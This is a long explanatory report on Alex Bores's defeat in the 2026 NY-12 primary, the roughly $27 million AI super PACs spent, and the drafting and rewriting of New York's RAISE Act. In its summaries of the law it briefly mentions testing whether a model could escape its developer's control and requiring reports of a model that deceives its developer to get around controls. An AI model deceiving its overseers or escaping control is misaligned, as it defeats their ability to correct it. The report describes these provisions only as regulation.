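# Alex Bores's defeat in the 2026 NY-12 Democratic primary and the $27 million spent on it by AI super PACs

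## The district, the candidates and the rules on outside money

On June 23, 2026, State Assembly member Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), in central Manhattan. Alex Bores, also an Assembly member, came second, four points behind. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Super PACs on opposite sides of the dispute over AI regulation had spent about $27 million on the race. These political committees may spend without limit if they keep their spending separate from any candidate's.

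A network funded by investors and an executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent roughly $8 million of the $27 million opposing Bores. Groups with links to Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, or to one of its investors spent roughly $19 million supporting him.

### Why the primary decides the seat

The winner of the Democratic primary in NY-12 can expect to go to Congress. Kamala Harris won 81 percent of the district's vote in the 2024 presidential election and Donald Trump won 17 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *New York's 12th Congressional District election, 2026*. The Cook Political Report rates NY-12 at D+33, meaning that the district voted 33 points more Democratic than the country over the last two presidential elections. Only eight districts lean more Democratic. Lasher's Republican opponent, Caroline Shinkle, had about $74,000 in the bank at the time of the primary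 and lost in November by roughly 77 percent to 20.

Many of the district's registered voters could not vote in the Democratic primary, the contest that mattered, because New York allows only enrolled party members to vote in a party's primary. Democrats make up two-thirds of the district's registered voters, Peltz and Izaguirre (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Jack Schlossberg, Kennedy scion and sardonic social media star, loses*. They outnumber Republicans by more than six to one, according to Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*. More than a fifth of registered voters therefore belong to neither major party.

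Such voters had until February 14 to switch their enrollment to the Democratic Party, according to Tompkins County's *Last day to change party enrollment is February 14* (2026), an upstate notice of a statewide rule. After that, only people who had not yet registered to vote could enroll as Democrats, until June 13. Most of the AI money was spent after February 14, when the primary electorate was already nearly fixed.

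That electorate is also small. In 2022, 89,736 people voted in the seat's previous contested Democratic primary, compared with 246,105 in that November's general election. About 108,000 voted in the 2026 primary, so the AI groups spent around $250 per voter.

Each voter in the NY-12 primary chose one candidate, and whoever got the most votes won, with no majority required. Some states hold a runoff between the top two candidates when the leader gets less than half the vote, but New York is not among the nine that USAFacts' *How do runoff elections work?* lists as scheduling runoffs for congressional primaries. *Ranked choice voting not on Bronx primary ballots, voters weigh in* (Israel, 2026) explains that New York City uses ranked-choice voting in primaries for mayor, City Council and a few other city offices. That system, which passes a ballot for an eliminated candidate to the voter's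 next choice, does not cover congressional primaries.

With eight candidates on the ballot, one could have won with a small share of the vote. FairVote's *What to Expect* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, cited polls in which 20 percent might have been enough. Lasher won with 39 percent. Carolyn Maloney, who held the seat under its older boundaries, also won her 2020 primary with a plurality, taking 42.7 percent and finishing about 3,300 votes ahead of her nearest challenger.

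More than a quarter of the 2026 voters chose someone other than Lasher or Bores, and under this rule their ballots did not record which of the two they preferred. The rule also meant that a group advertising against Bores could defeat him by turning enough voters away from him, without persuading them to support any particular rival.

### The district and Nadler's retirement

NY-12 runs roughly from 14th Street to 110th Street, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. It includes the Upper West Side and the Upper East Side, on either side of Central Park, all of Midtown, and neighborhoods further south such as Chelsea, Murray Hill and Gramercy. Hell Gate's *Talk Congress to Me* called it the richest district in the state. Its residents are also among the oldest and best educated of any district in the country, and their turnout is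 high. About 88,000 people voted in the primary held the same day in NY-10, just to the south, some 20,000 fewer than in NY-12, even though a sitting congressman was losing his seat in NY-10.

The district is politically divided between the West Side and the East Side. Until the 2022 election, Jerry Nadler represented much of the West Side in Congress and Maloney much of the East Side. Then a new map largely combined their districts, and the two incumbents had to run against each other. Nadler won with 55.4 percent to Maloney's 24.4. Our Town's *Will NY-12's Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026), published eight days before the 2026 vote, noted that the West Side had won recent contests between the two sides, but that a crowded field might break the pattern.

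The leading candidates in 2026 closely matched the district's old division between the West Side and the East Side. Lasher represented part of the West Side in the Assembly and was endorsed by Nadler, while Bores represented part of the East Side and was endorsed by Maloney. Lasher therefore started with a base in the half of the district whose candidate had won four years earlier. Any estimate of the AI money's effect has to account for this.

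Nadler, who had been in the House since 1992, announced on September 2, 2025, that his current term would be his last. *Democratic Rep. Jerry Nadler won't seek reelection in 2026* (Peller, 2025), published by ABC News, quotes his statement. The New York Times had published an interview with him the day before. He spoke in it of a "necessity for generational change in the party" and said that Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race had shaped his thinking, according to CBS News' *Democratic Rep. Jerry Nadler to retire from Congress*. He did not tell the newspaper whom he wanted as his successor, but he endorsed Lasher, his former aide, the following February.

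A seat this safe seldom opens up, and the winner can hope to keep it for decades. Many candidates ran. Several dropped out before the primary, including Erik Bottcher, then a City Council member, and Liam Elkind, who ran a nonprofit and had been challenging Nadler before Nadler announced his retirement. Both endorsed Lasher.

### The candidates

Lasher, who was 44, had spent most of his career working for other New York politicians. He was an aide to Nadler, then the city's chief lobbyist under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, chief of staff to the state attorney general and policy director for Governor Kathy Hochul. In between, he spent about three years at Sidewalk Labs, an urban technology company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He had held elected office only since January 2025. Talking Points Memo called him the "paid-his-dues Democrat" of the field, and Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg all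 backed him.

Bores, 35, had served in the Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data analysis company that does a lot of business with government agencies. He entered the race in October 2025. His law had made him known well outside his Assembly district. Much of the labor movement supported him, including the state AFL-CIO and the city's main teachers' union. According to Peltz and Izaguirre, he presented himself as a fresher face who had stood up to powerful interests.

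Jack Schlossberg, 33, is the grandson of President John F. Kennedy and had a large following on social media. He had a joint degree in law and business, had worked briefly at the State Department and had written some political pieces for Vogue. Throughout the campaign, he faced questions about whether that was enough experience. He led several polls in February and March.

George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, co-founded the Lincoln Project, which campaigns against Trump. He promised to serve a single term and spend it trying to impeach the president. Nina Schwalbe, a public health expert, had much less money and attention than the other four and took part in only one of the two June debates, but she finished ahead of Conway. Three other candidates, Laura Dunn, Chris Diep and Patrick Timmins, together took about 2 percent of the vote.

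The leading candidates differed little on policy. At a forum in April they appeared "aligned on much", with some divergence over how to deal with a hostile federal government, according to Our Town Downtown's *NY-12 Candidates Take on Key Issues, Trump in Panel at 92NY* (2026). In an interview with The New Yorker, Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed. Lasher, Bores, Conway and Schlossberg all supported continued arms sales to Israel, a contentious issue among the city's Democrats, though only Schlossberg wanted to restrict them to defensive weapons. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who lives in the district, endorsed candidates in three other House primaries but not in this one.

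Primary voters cannot use party labels, their easiest guide, to choose between candidates. When the candidates' platforms also match, voters have to rely on biography, endorsements, neighborhood and whatever they have heard about each candidate. Outside groups can buy a lot of influence over what voters hear.

### How outside money works

Federal limits on donations hold down candidates' own budgets. In the 2025–26 cycle, one person could give a congressional candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and companies could not give to candidates at all. By June 3, the eight candidates in NY-12 had raised about $17.7 million in total. Outside groups spent more than $39 million on the race, by Campbell and Wuthmann's count from federal records. That includes $10 million from Bloomberg, who was not part of the AI dispute, to a super PAC supporting Lasher,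 the winner.

Two court decisions in 2010 made spending on this scale possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict corporations' independent expenditures, meaning money they spend to urge a vote for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The same reasoning applied to unions. A federal appeals court then ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that groups that make only independent expenditures may accept contributions of any size. That ruling led to super PACs, which can take, for example, $10 million from one person or company, but may not take money from foreign nationals or federal contractors.

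In return for that freedom, super PACs may not coordinate their spending with candidates. If a super PAC makes an ad at a candidate's request, or settles its content or timing with the campaign, the law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. But a campaign may post its preferred messages on a public web page, and a super PAC may build its ads around them. Since 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, has also allowed campaigns and super PACs to work together on door-to-door canvassing. Candidates, including Bores and Lasher, still have no legal control over what a friendly super PAC spends or says.

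The public learns about super PAC spending much sooner than it learns about the donors. A super PAC must report independent expenditures within 48 hours once they reach $10,000 in a race. In roughly the last three weeks before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Each report lists the committee, the amount, the candidate and whether the money supported or opposed the candidate. Reporters can therefore track which committees are paying for ads in nearly real time.

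A committee names its donors only in its regular reports, which it files monthly or quarterly. For the NY-12 primary, a committee on the quarterly schedule had to file a special report by June 11 covering donations up to June 3. It had until July 15 to disclose later donations, and a committee on the monthly schedule had until July 20 to report its June donors. Both deadlines fell after the primary.

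Some donors' names never become public because they give through a nonprofit. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a "social welfare" organization that may take part in elections as long as politics is not its primary activity. It can accept unlimited donations and give money to a super PAC, and it generally does not have to publish its donors' names. The AI networks on both sides of the NY-12 race had a 501(c)(4) alongside their super PACs.

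Suppose a technology executive gives $1 million to such a nonprofit in April for its general work. On June 5 the nonprofit gives $400,000 to a super PAC, and on June 8 the super PAC spends it on a television ad against a candidate. The ad carries the super PAC's name. By June 9 anyone can look up the payment and its target on the FEC's website. On July 15, three weeks after the primary, the super PAC files its quarterly report, which lists the nonprofit as the donor of the $400,000. The executive's name appears nowhere unless the executive or the nonprofit publishes it. If the executive had told the nonprofit to pass the money on to the super PAC, the law would count the executive as the real donor and hiding the name would be illegal, but outsiders can't tell whether a gift came with that instruction.

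## The RAISE Act, from bill to signed law in 2025

Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in the Assembly in March 2025, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate. BillTrack50's *NY A06453* lists 47 other Assembly members as sponsors, including three Republicans and Lasher, who later finished first in NY-12, with Bores second. A co-sponsor in Albany only has to sign on to a colleague's bill, while Bores showed drafts to the big AI companies, negotiated over the text and defended it in public.

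Both chambers passed the bill on June 12, the Senate by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of its text in the new year. They passed the replacement in March 2026 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, which is quite different from the bill that technology investors fought in 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

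### What the legislature passed in June

The June bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) applied only to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one "frontier model" and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The definition also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means using a large model's output to train a small one with similar abilities.

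Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would reduce the risk of "critical harm", protect the model from theft, and test whether the model could escape the developer's control. The developer had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed, and send a copy to the state attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

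"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not cover deepfakes, biased hiring software or job losses.

Besides its paperwork requirements, the bill barred developers from releasing a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society said a lot would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", according to *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 report by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

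### Who lobbied, and what they argued

Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, wrote to the legislature's leaders to oppose the bill. It mainly defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The Alliance argued that developers of such models cannot foresee or control what strangers will do with them, so the bill would lead developers to keep their models out of New York. Local startups, it said, would then have to pay for models they had been getting for free, or use worse ones. The Alliance also called the 10²⁶ threshold a bad proxy for danger, because small, efficient models were already competing with the largest ones, but Hochul's rewrite kept the threshold.

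The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The sponsors replied that the bill covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing. That answers the objection for nearly all startups, but not for the few that raise enormous sums before they sell anything. Transformer's example was Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The reply also doesn't address the AI Alliance's point about free models, since startups could lose access to those models without being covered by the bill.

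The most active opponent was the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other state bills. Google showed the group's ads on RAISE more than six million times. Andreessen Horowitz also helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that later set out to defeat Bores. The sums in Albany were tiny compared with the $27 million that AI super PACs later spent on the NY-12 primary. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

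Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic took a public position on the bill when it passed. OpenAI did not respond to questions for TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark did complain that key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill was a risk to smaller companies. Gounardes said this criticism "misses the mark". By the time Hochul signed a softer, rewritten version, both companies had expressed support while calling for a federal law (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*).

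Labor groups, some startups and investors, and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. The San Francisco Public Press investigated the lobbying and found that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill supported it. In December, more than 150 parents signed a letter to Hochul organized by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and another advocacy group. Transformer also cited polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill, though people who approve of a bill when a pollster describes it won't necessarily choose a member of Congress because of it.

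Bores mainly argued that voluntary promises had failed. Leading AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but Bores told Transformer that they had since released models without doing the right checks or publishing safety information. He said that a company under pressure to raise money or meet a quarterly target has a strong incentive to cut corners on its safety plan, and that a legal minimum would counter that incentive. When Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI in the summer of 2025, he and Gounardes cited this as proof that the companies could comply with rules like theirs.

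### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can bargain over a bill after it has passed. She can wait until the end of the year to sign it, and can demand that legislators first promise to pass a set of changes, called a "chapter amendment", in the next session. In early December, Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its whole text crossed out. She had replaced it with a near copy of SB 53, the milder AI safety law that California had adopted in September, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. A source told Issie Lapowsky, who reported on the rewrite for Transformer, that the message was "take it or leave it".

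In her signing message, Hochul objected that the June bill lacked "adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Others suspected political pressure. Leading the Future launched an ad against Bores the same week news of the rewrite came out, more than six months before the primary, and one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that "the super PAC scared her". Hochul was also raising money for her reelection from both camps. Bores co-hosted an October fundraiser that brought her nearly $250,000, and the investor Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

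The sponsors won some things back. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but the final deal restored the June bill's 72-hour deadline. The deal also created a state office to oversee AI developers and required them to describe their safety measures "in detail". In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Bores said the deal had proved that California's law was "merely a first step" and not a ceiling. The table compares the June bill with the 2026 amendment, using the texts published by the New York State Senate.

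| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Published before release, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly; risk assessments summarized with each new model |
| Incidents to report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused death, injury or vast damage |
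| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | No bar |
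| Enforcement | Attorney general, who can seek fines and court orders | Attorney general, who can seek fines; the new office writes rules |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

With the release ban gone, a developer whose own tests show that a model is dangerous may still release the model but must publish a summary of the results. The law limits this freedom slightly by requiring the developer to follow the safety plan it writes, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. If the plan says the developer will hold back a model with a certain ability, that promise is binding while it remains in the plan. But the developer can change the plan, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

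The revenue test exempts a company from some of the act's requirements if it trains a powerful model before it earns much revenue. It must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the clause that sets the fines refers only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

In a few places, the amendment is stricter than the bill it replaced. It lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties to more than 50. It also covers risks from unreleased models that a company uses internally, and requires large developers to send the state a summary of those risks, normally every three months. Large developers must also register with the new office, disclose their main owners and pay the office's costs.

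### A worked example: stolen model weights

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has spent $500 million on computing for its frontier models. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, it learns that hackers have copied its newest model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, but the theft hasn't hurt anyone so far.

The June bill listed theft of a model's weights as a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. If the stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have had until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify the attorney general and the homeland security division. The report would have needed only the date, the reason the event qualified and a plain description. Failing to send it could have cost the company up to $10 million, or up to $30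 million if it had broken the law before.

Under the amended law, the company does not have to report the theft, because unauthorized access to weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone uses the stolen model two months later in an attack that injures a bystander, the company must report to the new office within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the theft led to the injury. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The maximum fine for a first failure is $1 million, equal to about four and a half hours of this company's revenue.

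Gounardes had seen the same gap in California's law and worded the June bill to close it, his spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press. The newspaper described the amendments as a shift from early warning to documentation after a disaster. That is mostly right, but the amended law still requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one has been harmed. This requirement applies only when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

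### One national rule or many state rules

Leading the Future objected more to states writing AI laws at all than to the details of the RAISE Act. Its leaders called RAISE an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American companies and "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so if each state writes its own rules, a developer must either meet all of them or follow the strictest ones nationwide. If it follows the strictest, a legislature in Albany or Sacramento is in effect making policy for the whole country. Large companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply, but small ones may not.

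New York weakened this argument by aligning its law with California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that because the two laws now largely match, developers do not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of a single federal rule had predicted. Even Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group that had lobbied against the bill, said the alignment would reduce the patchwork. The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her changes in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but still complained of "a growing patchwork". The Carnegie Endowment's conclusion applies only to laws on the most advanced models, and the next state to pass one need not copy California. States also regulate AI in hiring, lending and many other areas, where their rules may differ much more.

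The June bill tried to cover Chinese developers through a clause on distillation, aimed at companies like DeepSeek, which had reportedly used the technique. One of Lapowsky's sources said that by dropping the clause, Hochul's office "just let China off the hook". The clause would have done less than that suggests, because the bill's duties applied only to companies that passed the $100 million spending test. But the revenue test in the final law probably exempts more Chinese developers, which tend to earn less than American ones. It's also hard to see how publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents would make an American company lose its lead, especially when California already requires both. The release ban, which Hochul removed, might have delayed a model.

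Bores agreed that a federal law would be best. He told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists", and Gounardes said that Congress could not "legislate its way out of a paper bag". They disagreed with their opponents mainly about whether states may act until Congress sets a standard or must wait, even if it never does.

### Washington's attempts to block state laws

Congress nearly settled that question before Hochul made her decision. Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) noted that federal lawmakers were considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation on the day the RAISE Act passed. The House had put the ban in that year's budget bill without any federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for it. Members of both parties opposed it, including the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the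 Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Supporters of a ban tried again late in the year through the annual defense bill. Bores and Gounardes joined other state legislators in a letter urging Congress not to block state AI laws, Dayen reported in The American Prospect, and the ban failed again.

On December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump acted without Congress and issued an executive order against state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so this one told federal agencies to look for ways to do it. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to review those laws, after which the Federal Communications Commission would consider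 a national disclosure standard that could override them. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices takes precedence over state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described how these measures might be used against New York's law. The government could argue, for instance, that forcing a company to publish a safety plan violates its freedom of speech, or that New York was regulating business far beyond its borders.

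In June 2026, the month of the NY-12 primary, the Commerce Department's review was late and the Federal Trade Commission's statement was more than two months overdue, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. In April, the Justice Department had gone to court over Colorado's AI act rather than New York's, joining a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI to block the Colorado law.

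## Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, from August 2025

The Senate's vote on July 1, 2025, left states free to keep writing AI laws, and investors who wanted a single national rule turned to elections. In late August they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with pledges of more than $100 million for the 2026 midterms. According to Fortune (2025), the network planned to support friendly candidates from both parties in state and federal races, and to oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. It would start in California, Illinois, Ohio and New York, where legislators were already working on AI bills.

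Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run the network. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a large Republican consulting firm. Vlasto, a Democrat, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, according to the launch announcement reprinted in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). He is also the spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the new network.

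CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. It backed friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few prominent skeptics, including Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the banking committee and lost his seat. Congress later passed a law the crypto industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump won Ohio easily, but his defeat gave other politicians a reason to be careful about opposing the industry.

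### Who paid

Leading the Future also copied Fairshake's structure, according to *Networks*, Citation Needed's guide to political money from the tech industry. Most donations go to the main super PAC, which passes money to Think Big for Democratic races and to American Mission for Republican ones. The network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit is Build American AI.

Four people gave nearly all the money that the super PACs have disclosed. Leading the Future received $50.3 million between its founding and the end of 2025, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $12.5 million each. By June 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled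 their gifts to $25 million each. Their gifts and the Brockmans' combined $25 million account for $75 million of the $75.8 million that Citation Needed counted for the three super PACs.

The other well-known backers gave far less to the super PACs. They include the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Bores's former employer, the data company Palantir. Transformer's *Think Big*, a page that compiles the committee's federal filings, lists $500,000 from Conway and $24.5 million from Leading the Future, out of about $25 million raised by mid-October 2026. Almost all the money Think Big spent against Bores therefore came from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans.

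The network told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its super PACs had reported only $50.8 million. The difference could be unpaid pledges or gifts to Build American AI, but outsiders can't tell how much of each.

### OpenAI and its president

Many people described the campaign against Bores as OpenAI's because of the Brockmans' gifts. OpenAI rejected this three weeks before the primary in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and had no employee-funded PAC. It also said that the Brockmans had acted "in a personal capacity" and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations".

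Brockman gave his own reasons in a December 2025 post on X. He wrote that the government must work closely with "builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" so that AI is developed responsibly and the country stays competitive (Business Insider, 2026).

OpenAI's statement did not mention the role of Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, in setting up the network. Lehane held talks with his counterpart at Andreessen Horowitz before the launch, according to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* (2026) reported that he was one of several people who advised on the network's creation, and that people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI said that Lehane was consulted at the start and has no current involvement. Lehane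 has told reporters that he disliked some of the network's tactics.

Transformer also obtained text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. He wrote in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received OpenAI money, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's gift to the super PAC as OpenAI's. If so, his messages show that someone senior in the network did not distinguish between the company and its president, but they are not evidence of a secret corporate donation.

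Some of the network's positions also moved with OpenAI's in 2026. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a strong AI safety bill in Illinois, and Build American AI endorsed it soon afterwards, once it had passed. A lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI's influence may explain why the network sided against the firm whose founders are its biggest donors, or the network may have seen little point in fighting a bill that had already passed.

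OpenAI's president and his wife gave the super PACs about a third of their disclosed money, and an OpenAI executive helped design the network. There is no public evidence that OpenAI itself paid for the campaign against Bores or chose him as its target.

### Picking one sponsor

In his essay for The Nation, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), Bores recalled getting a call on November 16, 2025, warning him that the network had made him its top target. Moffatt and Vlasto announced it the next morning. They accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, and called for one national framework instead, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). The network promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised that to at least $10 million.

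Bores and his allies thought the campaign was aimed at other politicians. In their view, the network had singled him out and announced that it would attack him for sponsoring an AI law. It would then spend so much that legislators everywhere would notice and question whether sponsoring a similar bill was worth the risk. They believed one expensive campaign could stop many bills, including some not yet written.

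In Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, said the network's goal was "not actually to kill Alex's race" but to "scare other legislators into submission". In his view, the first ad showed politicians what would make them a target, and the second showed how much being targeted could hurt them.

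People who want AI regulation have an interest in portraying its opponents as bullies, but Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that had lobbied against the RAISE Act, gave a similar account. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said that super PAC strategies are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. The condition about industry input doesn't fit Bores very well, because he had shown his drafts to AI companies and dropped some of the requirements they most disliked, such as outside audits.

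The choice of race is further evidence that Leading the Future's aim was deterrence. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so replacing Bores with him would not obviously give the industry a friendlier vote in the House. Brad Carson, who leads the rival Public First network, said of Lasher, "He's very good on AI issues too", and added, "We win either way" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). If Leading the Future had cared only about how NY-12's representative would vote, it would have had little reason to spend $8 million there.

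Bores suggested another possible motive in The Nation, where he wrote that the industry did not want a member of Congress who understood its business and had already beaten it once. A member who writes AI bills and persuades colleagues to back them matters more to the industry than one who only votes for them. That would be a reason to prefer Lasher even if the two men agreed on every bill. The network could have had this motive as well as deterrence.

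The threat worried at least some of the people it was supposedly meant for. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, belongs with Bores to a group of about 20 state lawmakers working on technology who trade advice on bills and warn each other about the industry's latest arguments. "It's terrifying," Priestley told Politico, though she said the pressure had also made members keener to help one another. An anonymous source familiar with AI spending told Politico that the network had chosen an easy test, because any one candidate in a field of eight was likely to lose and the network could "call it a victory" whatever the cause.

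### The network's own account

Leading the Future says it favors regulation, so long as Congress takes the lead. On the day of the primary, a spokesperson told The New Republic that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that the network wanted a "transparent, national AI framework" (The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). Vlasto told CNBC in July that the network did not oppose state laws as such, citing its support for the final version of the RAISE Act. According to CNBC, the network had opposed Bores largely because of the tougher version he had pushed before Hochul rewrote it.

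This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Hochul's rewrite softened the bill so much that someone could sincerely oppose the June version and accept the final law. But the network had also objected to state AI laws in general. In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, which would have overridden even the final version of the RAISE Act. The network endorsed that version only in 2026 and kept spending against Bores afterwards.

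Vlasto also described the purpose of the ads differently from Bores. He told Politico that the network wanted to show that Bores was an "outlier", outside a sensible bipartisan majority that recognized AI's promise. He said Bores was "part of this 'doomer' ecosystem", using a mocking word for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Making one legislator look like a crank is also a way to warn others off his ideas, so Vlasto's account is closer to Billen's than it sounds.

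The network also claimed that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, but in this race Think Big spent first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Think Big had already spent more than $1 million against Bores when the Anthropic-backed Public First network began spending for him in February 2026. Kovacevich's version of the argument is more defensible. He said that investors created Leading the Future because Anthropic had been supporting state AI laws, and that without that support "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

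### From the patchwork to Palantir

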